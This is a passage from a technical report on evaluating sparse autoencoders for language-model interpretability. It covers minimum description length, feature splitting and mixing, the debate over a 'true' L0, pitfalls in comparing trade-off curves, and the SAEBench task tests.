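Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the principle on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They set a maximum error, trained BatchTopK SAEs with various widths and average explanation sizes that stayed within it, and rounded the latents' values as coarsely as that limit allowed, to about 5 bits each. They calculated each SAE's description length from how often each rounded value occurred.

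Narrow SAEs with many active latents needed long messages because they sent many values. Their latents showed small fragments of digits. Very wide SAEs with few active latents also needed long messages, because naming a latent took more bits, and their latents resembled whole digits from the dataset. The SAEs in between had the shortest messages, and their latents showed strokes that several digits share. Most people would choose strokes as the parts of a digit, so the result is encouraging, but it rests on looking at a sample of latents, and the dataset is very simple.

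Description length can also discourage feature splitting, in which a wider SAE replaces one latent with several narrower ones. Some splits are useful distinctions, while others produce dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts. Suppose that A and B are binary features. An SAE can have one latent for each and use both when A and B occur together. It can also have three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together, so that no more than one is ever active. Both SAEs give the same reconstruction. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the features' frequencies and $p_{AB}$ is how often they occur together, L0 is $p_A + p_B$ with two latents and $p_A + p_B - p_{AB}$ with three. Splitting therefore lowers L0 if the features ever occur together.

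To calculate description length, Ayonrinde and colleagues use the entropy of each latent,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is the average number of bits needed to say whether a latent with firing rate $p$ is active. With two latents the message takes $H(p_A) + H(p_B)$ bits, and with three it takes $H(p_A - p_{AB}) + H(p_B - p_{AB}) + H(p_{AB})$. The table applies these formulas to two features that each occur on 10 per cent of inputs.

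| A and B occur together on | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

Giving a combination of features its own latent makes the message longer when the features are independent and occur together 1 per cent of the time, but shorter when they occur together 8 per cent of the time, which means they nearly always appear as a pair. The break-even point is about 2.5 per cent, where the correlation is only 0.16, so description length still permits a good deal of splitting.

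The preference also depends on coding each latent separately. Anyone who knows which of the three latents is active knows whether A and B are present, and vice versa. An ideal code for all the latents at once would therefore be equally long for both dictionaries.

L0 and description length can also rank SAEs differently when features form a hierarchy. An ordinary SAE might have one latent for birds and another for all other animals. It could instead have a latent for animals and a second for birds that the sender mentions only when the animal latent is active. The hierarchy always takes fewer bits, but its L0 is higher because a bird activates two latents. The saving can be very small. If 10 per cent of inputs involve animals and half of those involve birds, the message shrinks from 0.573 to 0.569 bits, while L0 rises from 0.10 to 0.15.

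### Messages for explanations of varying size

The following extension to explanations of varying size is original to this report. Under the simple formula, an input with $k(x)$ active latents takes $k(x) \times (B + \log_2 D)$ bits. Each active latent adds the same number of bits, so for a given $B$ and $D$, the average message length depends only on average L0. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with the same width and average L0 therefore have the same average message length, however unevenly BatchTopK distributes active latents across inputs.

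The simple formula wastes bits, however, because it pays for the order in which the sender lists the latents, and the order doesn't matter. There are $\binom{D}{k}$ possible sets of $k$ latents, so naming the whole set at once takes only $\log_2\binom{D}{k}$ bits. Going from $k$ to $k+1$ latents adds

$$\log_2\frac{D-k}{k+1}$$

bits, which falls as $k$ grows. With 16,384 latents in the dictionary, the first active latent costs 14 bits, the 32nd about 9 and the 80th less than 8. The cost is thus a concave function of size, and varying the size around a given average lowers the average cost.

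| Active latents | Bits to name the set |
|---|---|
| 8 | 97 |
| 32 | 330 |
| 56 | 535 |

If half the inputs have 8 active latents and half have 56, the average is again 32, but naming the active latents takes an average of 316 bits instead of 330. The receiver also needs one bit to know which size to expect, so the saving is about 13 bits. Sending the values takes an average of 224 bits in both cases, so the whole message is just over 2 per cent shorter.

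Announcing each size takes more bits when sizes can take many values instead of two. If the sizes follow a bell curve around 32, a fixed size gives the shorter message until the standard deviation reaches about 15, because announcing the sizes takes more bits than varying them saves.

Firing rates can affect the bit count more than explanation sizes do. The two small tables in the first section had the same average L0 but different firing rates. With rates of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the entropies add up to 2.6 bits per token. The first latent adds nothing to this total because the receiver already knows it is always active. With all four rates at 0.5, the total is 4 bits. When the sender codes each latent separately, two SAEs with the same firing rates have equally long names on average, however many latents are active on individual inputs. For example, if an SAE has 16,384 latents that are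 each active on one token in 512, the average is 334 bits.

Dividing features unevenly across inputs makes little difference to explanation length in bits, and matching average L0 at equal width is a reasonable shortcut as long as firing rates are similar. A human reader's effort may grow quite differently with explanation size.

### Comparing codes with different structures

Bits are most useful when explanations consist of different kinds of parts. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) groups directions into blocks. A block is active or inactive as a whole, and an active block can contribute any combination of its directions. This suits concepts that vary continuously. In the image model InceptionV1, one block responded to curves of every orientation, while each SAE latent covered a narrow range. An active block of four directions could count as one part or as four,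 so comparing L0 can't show which explanation is simpler.

Fel and colleagues compare messages instead. With $G$ blocks, of which $k$ are active, the length per activation is

$$\log_2\binom{G}{k} + L(\text{values}) + L(\text{residual}) + \frac{L(\text{dictionary})}{N}$$

The terms count the bits needed to name the active blocks, send the numbers inside them, correct any error above the tolerance, and send the dictionary once for $N$ activations. Because the total includes the correction, we can compare codes with different reconstruction errors. The tolerance also determines how precisely each number is sent. A number with variance $\sigma^2$ takes $\tfrac12\log_2(1+\sigma^2/\delta)$ bits at a tolerated error of $\delta$, so a number whose variance is 15 times the tolerance takes 2 bits.

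To choose the tolerance, they degraded the activations of DINOv3, another image model, and measured its performance on three tasks. Performance at classifying images and marking out objects hardly fell until 20 per cent of the variance was gone. Estimating depth needed about 90 per cent of the variance to keep 95 per cent of its accuracy. They allowed an error of 20 per cent in their main comparison.

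They trained 288 models of three types, with 4,096 to 32,768 blocks and between one and 32 directions per block. A model with one direction per block is an SAE. For the type whose directions are perpendicular within each block, messages were shortest with two to four directions per block, and shorter than the SAE's at every number of blocks and active blocks. Blocks with 16 directions available effectively used about three on average.

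Fel and colleagues stress how many fewer bits it takes to name active blocks than individual directions. With 8,192 blocks of four directions and 16 blocks active, naming the active blocks takes 164 bits. In an SAE with the same total number of directions and the same number active, naming the 64 active directions out of 32,768 takes 664 bits. But their main comparison holds the number of blocks equal, so the corresponding SAE has 8,192 directions with 16 active, and naming those also takes 164 bits. Larger blocks need fewer bits in total in that comparison because they leave a smaller residual to correct, which saves more bits than sending the extra numbers adds.

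The result was weaker for blocks whose directions didn't have to be perpendicular. Their best size was one to three, so an ordinary SAE was sometimes as good as any alternative. In the remaining type, the number of active blocks varies between inputs, and Fel and colleagues put its average into $\log_2\binom{G}{k}$. Since that function is concave, this overstates the bits needed to identify the active blocks, but it also omits the bits needed to state how many there are. The differences between neighbouring block sizes were small, and Fel and colleagues trust only the general finding that moderately sized blocks shorten the message.

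### Precision, error and readability

Rankings by description length can change with the precision of the values. Suppose an SAE with 4,096 latents must activate 64 of them to reach a given error, while an SAE with 65,536 must activate only 54. At 7 bits per value, the simple formula gives the narrow SAE the shorter description, with 1,216 bits against 1,242. At 12 bits per value, the wide SAE has the shorter one, with 1,512 bits against 1,536. Ayonrinde and colleagues limit the choice of precision by using the coarsest values that stay within the tolerated error.

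Some parts of the dictionary also need more precision than others. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide a model's weights into parts and try to use as few as possible on each input. They argue that a frequently used part needs more precision, because a rounding error in it does damage every time the part is used. If the damage grows with the square of the error, a part used four times as often needs one more bit per number. But frequent parts also take fewer bits to name, as the always-active latent showed, so description length favours them only if the bits saved on naming exceed the extra bits needed for precision.

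Requiring equal error doesn't ensure that two explanations preserve the same information. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and L0 while each preserves something that the other loses. Deshpande also trained pairs of BatchTopK SAEs on GPT-2 Small, adding to one of each pair a penalty for distorting what simple linear predictors could read from the activations. The SAEs with the penalty had 10.6 to 11.4 per cent less of this distortion at nearly the same reconstruction error and L0, but they did worse on the Mary-and-John task. The two SAEs in each pair would produce messages of about the same length, so an MDL comparison based on squared error would miss both differences.

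*A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* describes a theorem that may make the choice of code seem less arbitrary. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs that produce the same data differ by at most a constant, however long the data. But the tutorial also warns that this ideal form of the principle can't be applied in practice. It also wouldn't give researchers the explanations they want. If the receiver has a copy of GPT-2, the sender can transmit just the text, which takes at most 15.6 bits per token, and the receiver can run the model to obtain the exact activations. That message is about a ninetieth as long as the SAE's, but it doesn't explain how the model represents the text.

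Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore don't accept just any short code. They also require independent additivity, which means that the explanation of several latents together is approximately the sum of their separate explanations:

$$e\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big) \approx \sum_i e(z_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the contribution of latent $i$ and $e$ is its explanation. Without this property, a reader might have to understand how latents interact, and 25,000 latents form more than 300 million pairs. An SAE has the property because each active latent adds its own direction to the reconstruction. Raw text does not, because a word's contribution to an activation depends on the other words. The property also requires the lengths of the separate descriptions to add up to the total, so naming a whole set of latents at once can't save bits.

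Independent additivity excludes many unreadable codes, but not all. A lookup table meets the formal condition. Dense activations also meet it, as Ayonrinde and colleagues say when they calculate the 5,376 bits, though they also give dense activations as an example of values too entangled to interpret.

Ayonrinde later co-wrote *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026), which accounts for readability separately. It divides description length into a representation cost, for describing the parts and how they connect, and an interpretation cost, for relating the parts to human concepts. Compression improves an explanation only if it lowers the representation cost by at least as much as it raises the interpretation cost. For example, a new dictionary is worse if it saves 200 bits of representation per explanation but its latents take 300 more bits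 to relate to familiar concepts. Researchers can calculate the representation cost, but the interpretation cost depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures they expect people to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. They prove that compression then always helps if the code ranks structures in the same order as their actual interpretation cost.

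Bushnaq and colleagues question what the short description should describe. SAEs shorten the description of activations, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues shorten the description of the weights used on each input. They ultimately want a short description of the computation, but they have no general measure of how simple a computation is. A short description of the weights can still be, in effect, a lookup table, in which each input has its own made-up part that happens to produce the right output. To exclude such tables, they require that removing any combination of the parts a model supposedly doesn't need on an input leaves its output unchanged. Their decomposition of a small language model with 67 million parameters met this requirement only partly. In a search for harmful combinations, those found after 20 steps changed the output moderately, and those found after 320 steps changed it drastically.

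## Whether there is a correct L0, and when trade-off curves mislead

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a set of activations has a true L0, the average number of features present in an input, and that an SAE trained at any other L0 learns the wrong features. A trade-off curve instead treats explanation size as a free choice, where shorter explanations fit less well and each user picks a compromise. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right, an SAE with too low an L0 doesn't give a rougher version of the correct explanation, because its latents stand for different things. The companion post, *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, draws the strictest conclusion, that only the true L0 is valid.

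### Why too few latents lead to mixing

The smallest example has two perpendicular features, each of strength 1 when present, and an SAE that may use only one latent per input. If each feature has its own latent, the SAE reproduces single-feature inputs exactly but loses one feature when both occur. It can do better by pointing the first latent between the two features, mixing the first and second in a 6:4 ratio.

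| Input contains | Share of inputs | Error, separate latents | Error, mixed first latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 40% | 0 | 0.31 |
| Both features | 40% | 1 | 0.08 |
| Second feature only, or neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.15 |

Mixing cuts the average error by more than half. But the first latent then partly represents the second feature too, so reading it as a detector of only the first feature is misleading.

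Trained SAEs also mix features when L0 is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial data from five features, each present in 40 per cent of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 tends to occur together with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. They used BatchTopK, which allows a fractional L0, so an L0 of 1.8 means keeping 900 values in a batch of 500 inputs. At an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five features exactly. They started training the SAE at 1.8 from the correct solution, to rule out a bad starting point as the cause of any errors, but training moved away from it. The latents for features 1 to 4 each picked up some of feature 0 and nothing of one another. When feature 0 instead tended to be absent when the others were present, these latents picked up a negative amount of it. Negative mixing, such as a latent for French poetry containing a negative amount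 of a Harry Potter feature, could be widespread in language models because most concepts have nothing to do with each other.

They also prove that, for a simplified TopK SAE, the correct directions are not even a local minimum of the error if some inputs have more than $k$ features. Suppose latent $i$ is active and feature $j$ is present but misses the cut. Tilting latent $i$ slightly towards feature $j$, by an amount $\varepsilon$, changes the squared error on that input by about

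$$-2\,m_i m_j\,\varepsilon$$

where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features. On all other inputs the error grows only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, so a small enough tilt always pays.

Strengths are positive, so this proof always predicts a positive tilt. It doesn't explain the negative mixing, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso connect the two. The negative mixing may come from the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$, which the proof leaves out. This constant can supply the average amount of a feature that the latents omit, and other latents can then adjust that amount up or down.

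### How a curve rejects the right dictionary

A larger model has 50 perpendicular features with randomly chosen correlations. The most common feature is present in 34.5 per cent of inputs and the rarest in 5 per cent, with the rates falling in equal steps. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the true L0 as 11, but these rates add to 9.9, and the latest version of the paper still has the mismatch. The rates are probably wrong, because the published error of 4.88 fits an L0 of 11 better. According to the companion post, features have an average strength of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.15. If an SAE with the correct directions kept only the strongest five features per input on average, its error would be about 3.8 with 9.9 features per input and about 4.8 with 11.

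That error comes from an SAE that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built directly from the 50 true features and limited to an L0 of 5. An SAE trained at the same L0 had an error of 2.73, which is 44 per cent lower. It would therefore rank higher in a results table, although every one of its latents was a mixture of features. At an L0 of 1, the trained SAE again had the lower error, but its latents bore almost no relation to the true features. The two curves meet at the true L0 of 11, where training finds the true features exactly. On this data, then, the trade-off curve is misleading below the true L0, and nobody knows the true L0 for a language model.

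Too high an L0 also damages the SAE, but differently: many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18. An earlier post, *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, gives the likely reason. An SAE with more active latents than it needs can reproduce an input perfectly in several ways, and training pushes it neither toward nor away from the correct one. The SAE still learned the correct features when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training at an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, but many latents stayed wrong when they started at 2 and raised it to 11.

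The earlier post also describes a way to train without knowing the true L0 exactly. Its model has 20 features and a true L0 of about 5 (the published rates suggest about 6.3). Training on the sum of two equally weighted reconstruction errors, one with 4 latents and one with 8, still produced some mixing. When the error with 8 latents had 20 times as much weight as the other, the SAE recovered every feature. Multi-TopK also adds two reconstruction errors, but it gives the error with more latents only an eighth as much weight as the other. If the smaller number of latents is below the true L0, that weighting may do little to prevent mixing.

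### Looking for the true L0 in language models

Researchers don't know a language model's true features, so they need an indirect sign that an SAE has the wrong L0. The first version of *Sparse but Wrong*, from August 2025, claimed to provide a method for determining the correct L0, but the latest version offers a proxy that can help guide the search for it.

The original proxy was the decoder projection score, which measures how strongly activations align with latents that should be inactive. Researchers project each activation in a batch onto all the decoder directions, sort the results from largest to smallest, and take the value at rank $n$ per input, where $n$ is far larger than any plausible L0. If every latent represents one feature, most directions are unrelated to a given input, and the projection at that rank is close to zero. Latents that contain a little of many features align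 weakly with almost every activation, which raises the score. For SAEs with about 32,000 latents, $n = 16{,}000$ worked best.

The latest version uses a simpler measure, the average similarity between pairs of decoder directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{D}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\big|\cos(d_i, d_j)\big|$$

If two otherwise perpendicular latents of length one both contain 0.3 of the same third feature, their similarity rises from 0 to 0.09. In the 50-feature model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of 11.

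Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained SAEs at many sizes on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. On layer 7 of the Llama model, the decoder projection score had a clear minimum at an L0 of around 200. On layer 5 of the Gemma model, the score rose sharply below about 200 and was almost flat above, where it reached its lowest point. In both cases, sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents can detect a known concept, worked best near 200. On layer 12 of Gemma, the score for BatchTopK was lowest between 200 and 250. For JumpReLU, the minimum was clear only at $n = 16{,}000$, and probing performance also dropped less at high L0, perhaps because each latent can keep its own threshold near the right value.

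The agreement with sparse probing is the best evidence that we can learn something about real models from the toy ones, but it is only approximate. The pairwise measure tends to be lowest at a slightly smaller L0 than the projection score. It agrees better with probes that use one latent, while the projection score agrees better with probes that use 16. An automatic search for the best L0 worked well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

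Even a rough answer near 200 would matter for published comparisons. Most SAEs on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring them, have an L0 below 100. Bussmann and colleagues used L0 values of 16, 32 and 64 on layer 12 of this same Gemma model. If the correct L0 there is over 200, all three values fall in the range where a lower error can come from more effective mixing. Karvonen and colleagues found that most differences between types of SAE faded above an L0 of 100, which would fit that explanation but doesn't establish it.

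### When the number of features varies between inputs

The true L0 is an average, and an SAE can match it while using the wrong number of latents on every input. Suppose half of all inputs contain 2 features and the other half contain 20. The true L0 is 11. A TopK SAE with $k = 11$ uses nine latents too many on half the inputs and nine too few on the rest.

BatchTopK can in principle use 2 features on one input and 20 on another. In the toy models, present features have strengths near 1 and absent features have a strength of zero, so the largest values in a batch mark the features that are present. This explains how BatchTopK could recover every feature in the five-feature model, where the number of features also varies by input. If the five features were independent, only 35 per cent of inputs would have exactly two, and 32 per cent would have more. In a real model, weak features and overlapping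 directions make present and absent features harder to tell apart, so setting the right average L0 gives less assurance that BatchTopK will pick the right features.

For TopK, the proof about tilting implies that the pressure to mix disappears only if no input has more than $k$ features, so $k$ would have to equal the maximum number of features per input, not the mean. Most inputs would then have more latents than they need, which can cause the errors of too high an L0. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, also define the correct size by the maximum. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ features from some dictionary. They prove that if the inputs are varied enough, any smaller dictionary that reproduces all of them exactly must use at least $2K$ directions on some input.

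Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) come closest to a test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They generated activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 features, each present independently in 0.625 per cent of inputs. Inputs have 20 features on average, but by the binomial formula only about 9 per cent have exactly 20, and about 44 per cent have more. They trained four types of SAE on these activations, each with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20.

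TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features even though it used the wrong number of latents on nine inputs out of ten. BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which could use the right number on each input, recovered almost none. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing width, also recovered almost none. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The three types that failed still explained about 67 per cent of the variance. A correct average L0 is therefore not enough to find the right features, even on data made for the purpose.

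Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit, which leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. TopK may also have escaped serious mixing because the features were rare. Any two occur together in only one input in 25,600, so tilting a latent towards any one other feature helps very little. TopK did worse when the features' frequencies varied widely, as they seem to in language models. It then recovered 43 per cent of features, while the other types recovered 7 to 9 per cent, mainly the most common ones.

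This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variation in the number of features per input, because it has no comparison dataset in which every input contains exactly 20 features. None of these studies changes the spread of that number while holding its mean fixed, so there is no direct evidence of how much worse an SAE's features become when its average L0 is right but its L0 on individual inputs is wrong.

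### Objections to a single correct L0

The case for a true L0 is strongest on synthetic data, where activations are constructed as sums of a fixed list of features. Researchers disagree about whether language models have such a list. *HiPACE* (2026), a study of how SAEs merge related features, calls it an open question whether a uniquely correct dictionary exists, since separately trained SAEs decompose the same activations inconsistently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they considered only single-direction features and tested only a few layers, though they see no reason to expect other layers to behave differently.

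The correct L0 also depends on the dictionary's width. A narrower SAE may have latents for only some of the features, so fewer latents should be active on each input. In the 50-feature model, the correct L0 falls from 11 to 7.6 for a narrower SAE. SynthSAEBench, a larger artificial benchmark, has an average of 34 active features per input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on it with a quarter as many latents as there are features, and found that an L0 of 25 suited most of them.

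A reader of the earlier post worried that a language model might have an almost endless number of increasingly rare features. The reply was that L0 counts only the features active at once, which may be few even if the model has many. It added that width and L0 are separate settings, and that each width has its own correct L0. This is a reasonable answer, but it weakens the original claim, because the correct L0 would then depend on the text and dictionary width as well as the layer. Comparing a narrow and a wide SAE at the same L0 would therefore put at least one of them at the wrong size.

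SynthSAEBench also shows no L0 at which an SAE gets everything right. No SAE trained at an L0 between 15 and 45 came close to detecting the features perfectly. The best, a Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 means that latents are active exactly when their features are present. At a higher L0, latents missed their features less often but also fired more often when the features were absent, so the best L0 depends on which error matters more. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, a later study of similar SAEs, Chanin (2026) used two scores for agreement with the true features, one based on directions and the other on when latents fire. For most types of SAE, one score fell as L0 rose, while the other rose or stayed level.

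Real models may also tolerate a fairly wide range of sizes. Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise whole texts. They used $k = 32$ for a dictionary of 4,096 latents and 64 or 128 for larger ones. About 70 per cent of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAE had a match in every larger SAE. However, a match required a cosine similarity of only 0.7, which allows about half of a direction's squared length to lie outside the direction it matches, so much mixing could go unnoticed.

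The same study supports the view that too small a $k$ is harmful. As dictionaries grew, a latent for texts beginning with "a" was replaced by narrower ones, such as latents for "ab" and "ap", and a general "a" latent returned only at the largest widths. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries the same $k$ as the largest, the general latent no longer disappeared, although researchers had usually blamed this kind of splitting on dictionary width.

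### Points that don't line up

Curves can also mislead because penalty-trained SAEs rarely hit their target L0 exactly, and small differences in L0 affect the error. In the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4, raising $k$ from 32 to about 35 with 131,072 latents lowers the error by 1.5 per cent. Two equally good methods would differ by that much if one missed its target by a tenth. A mismatch of this size would matter for reported gaps such as the 2.65 per cent difference in reconstruction error between Elimadi's robust and standard models. Plotting each SAE at its measured L0 removes the problem as long as there are other points nearby to compare it with.

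When two methods have no measured points at the same L0, researchers have to estimate values between points. Suppose they trained one method at L0 values of 32 and 64, and a rival has an L0 of 48. The same formula gives the first method errors of 0.419 and 0.375. A straight line between them gives 0.397 at 48, but an SAE trained at 48 would have an error of 0.392. The rival would seem 1 per cent better even if it were exactly as good. With a logarithmic axis for L0, a straight line gives 0.393, which is much closer. Wider gaps between points make the bias larger, and when the curve bends this way, the bias always favours the method that was measured directly.

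Tuning is harder to equalise. A curve is supposed to show the best a method can do at each size, and the best of many attempts looks better than a single attempt. If errors are normally distributed across runs of the same method, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 standard deviations below the average. Giving every method identical settings doesn't solve this, because settings developed for one method may suit another badly. On SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs did poorly at low L0, apparently because many of their latents had died. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dead latents with a modified auxiliary loss. Before that change, the curve would have suggested a basic weakness in the method, although part of the problem was how it was trained.

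### Choosing at random between two SAEs

A straight line between two points on a trade-off curve has a concrete meaning. Take one SAE with size $k_A$ and error $E_A$ and another with size $k_B$ and error $E_B$. For each input, use the first with probability $p$ and the second otherwise. The averages are then

$$\bar k = p\,k_A + (1-p)\,k_B, \qquad \bar E = p\,E_A + (1-p)\,E_B$$

As $p$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $(\bar k, \bar E)$ moves along the straight line between the two SAEs. Anyone who has both SAEs can reach every point on this line without training anything new, so the line is a fair way to interpolate between them.

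The line also sets a minimum standard. Suppose a method's SAEs have errors of 0.50 at an L0 of 20, 0.47 at 40 and 0.30 at 80. Using the first SAE on a random two thirds of inputs and the third on the rest also gives an average L0 of 40, but with an error of 0.43. The SAE trained at 40 is therefore worse than a random mix of the other two, and a rival method that beats it at 40 may do so only because that SAE was trained badly.

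Mixing gives no gain where the curve is convex, meaning each additional latent reduces error less than the one before. By the GPT-4 formula, the error is 0.42 at 32 latents and 0.34 at 128. Mixing these two SAEs to average 64 latents gives an error of 0.39, compared with 0.37 for an SAE trained at 64.

The argument also applies to variance explained, because the total variance is the same for both SAEs. For the language model's loss, the random choice must be made once per text, not once per token, because changing an activation can also affect the predictions for later tokens. Randomly assigning each prompt one of two circuits would similarly justify the straight lines that MIB draws between circuits of different sizes.

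The argument fails on a logarithmic axis. The point halfway between 32 and 128 is then 64, where a straight line gives an error of about 0.38. But an even random mix has an average L0 of 80, and the mix that averages 64 has an error of 0.39. The logarithmic line is a better guess at what a newly trained SAE would achieve, but mixing cannot reach it, so researchers who use it should present it as an estimate.

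A limit on the size of each explanation also rules out mixing. If no input may have more than 64 latents, a mix of 32 and 128 that averages 64 breaks the limit on a third of inputs. Mixing doesn't help find correct features either. In the 50-feature model, choosing between the SAEs trained at 5 and 18 could give an average of 11, exactly the true L0, but both dictionaries would still contain mixed features.

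### What the curves are good for

Defenders of trade-off curves can accept most of these faults and still treat a good curve as necessary but not sufficient. An SAE that reconstructs activations badly even with hundreds of latents is leaving something out, whatever its latents mean. Evidence that a good curve is not sufficient also comes from real models. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on language models while keeping every decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. These SAEs explained 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for ordinary ones. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), TopK explained more variance than an alternative that spreads activity over groups of correlated features, but some of TopK's latents were near duplicates, with similarities of about 0.99.

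A dictionary can have good features without having the best trade-off curve. The SAE built from the true features has a high error at an L0 of 5, and on SynthSAEBench the Matryoshka SAEs had the best features despite explaining less variance than other types. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, showed the reverse pattern. A bad result at small sizes is therefore only weak evidence against a dictionary, though it is stronger evidence if it persists at large sizes.

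Trade-off curves are also easy to compute and fairly consistent across training runs. Computing reconstruction error requires only the activations and the SAE, with no labelled concepts or second language model to judge the results. Chanin compared 34 measures of SAE quality on four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, training each variant three times. Only seven measures showed differences between the variants that clearly exceeded the noise from training, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the others, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

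## Judging by tasks and known features instead of size

Researchers use SAEs to find concepts inside a model, change its behaviour or remove a bias. Explanation size and reconstruction error are only stand-ins for success at these tasks, so some researchers prefer to measure that success directly. They judge SAEs by how well they do the task and treat L0 as a setting to tune. This approach depends on tests that reliably distinguish good SAEs from bad ones, which have proved hard to build.

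### The eight tests in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because most papers on new SAE designs reported little beyond trade-off curves. They trained over 200 SAEs with average L0s from about 20 to 1,000 on two language models, Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. The SAEs cover seven designs: the original penalty-trained design (ReLU), its p-annealing variant, Gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. SAEBench scores each SAE on eight tests.

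| Test | What researchers do | Latents used |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Put the reconstruction into the model and measure the damage to its predictions | All active ones |
| Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe a latent, then predict from the description which texts activate it | 1 |
| Sparse probing | Train a classifier for a known concept, such as French text, on a few latents | 1, 2 or 5 |
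| Feature absorption | Check whether a general latent is inactive on inputs where it should be active | 1 to 10 per concept |
| RAVEL | Copy latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to change the country but not the language | No set number |
| Unlearning | Suppress latents tied to dangerous biology and check what the model still knows | 10 or 20 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Remove latents tied to an irrelevant attribute from a biased classifier | 5 to 500 |
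| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Remove latents tied to one class and check whether classifiers for other classes suffer | 5 to 500 |

SCR starts with a classifier that has learned the wrong thing. Researchers train it to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender works as well as profession. They then set the latents most closely tied to gender to zero and test the classifier on a balanced set of biographies. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that this restores:

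$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{removed}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

If the biased classifier is right 60 per cent of the time and one trained directly on profession is right 90 per cent of the time, there is a 30-point gap between them. Removing the latents scores 0.5 if it raises the biased classifier's accuracy to 75 per cent.

TPP applies the same idea to several classes at once. If removing the latents for "dentist" lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy by 12 percentage points and the other classifiers' accuracy by an average of 2, the score is 0.10.

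Feature absorption is a direct result of limiting explanation size. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with a latent for each concept should activate both on the word "pig". It can activate one fewer by leaving the mammal latent inactive on pigs and including the mammal direction in the pig latent. The mammal latent then means "mammals except pigs". In real SAEs the exceptions can be arbitrary. For example, a latent for words that start with S might miss 5 per cent of them for no obvious reason. Because absorption lets an SAE use another latent to reduce error elsewhere, choosing SAEs by their error at equal L0 favours those with more absorption.

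### Better features with worse reconstruction

Matryoshka SAEs are the clearest case of a method that looks worse on a trade-off curve and better on tasks. Their training loss adds up the errors of several nested dictionaries:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents only. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use sizes of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096. The first 128 latents have to reconstruct every activation without the later ones, so they learn common, general concepts. A mammal latent among them has to be active on pigs, because the pig latent comes later and isn't part of that reconstruction. This requirement probably also explains the worse reconstruction, since the full dictionary could achieve a lower error without it.

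On Gemma 2 2B with about 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight tests: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. TopK and BatchTopK recovered more of the model's loss. Matryoshka SAEs led by 30 to 40 per cent on absorption and SCR, and this lead grew with dictionary size because widening the other types generally worsened their scores on both tests. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that wider dictionaries split concepts into narrower latents, while Matryoshka's nested design keeps the general ones.

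Two other types also ranked differently on tasks than on reconstruction. P-annealing SAEs beat Gated SAEs on absorption but recovered less of the loss. ReLU SAEs, the worst at recovering loss, had the best single-latent probing scores at L0 values above 200.

Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than the other SAEs above an L0 of 200. Their advantage on SCR also didn't appear on Pythia-160M, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to the small model's weaker representation of concepts such as professions. The nested design hasn't ended absorption either. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* that absorption still damages the concept hierarchies of current SAEs trained on images.

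### The best L0 depends on the task

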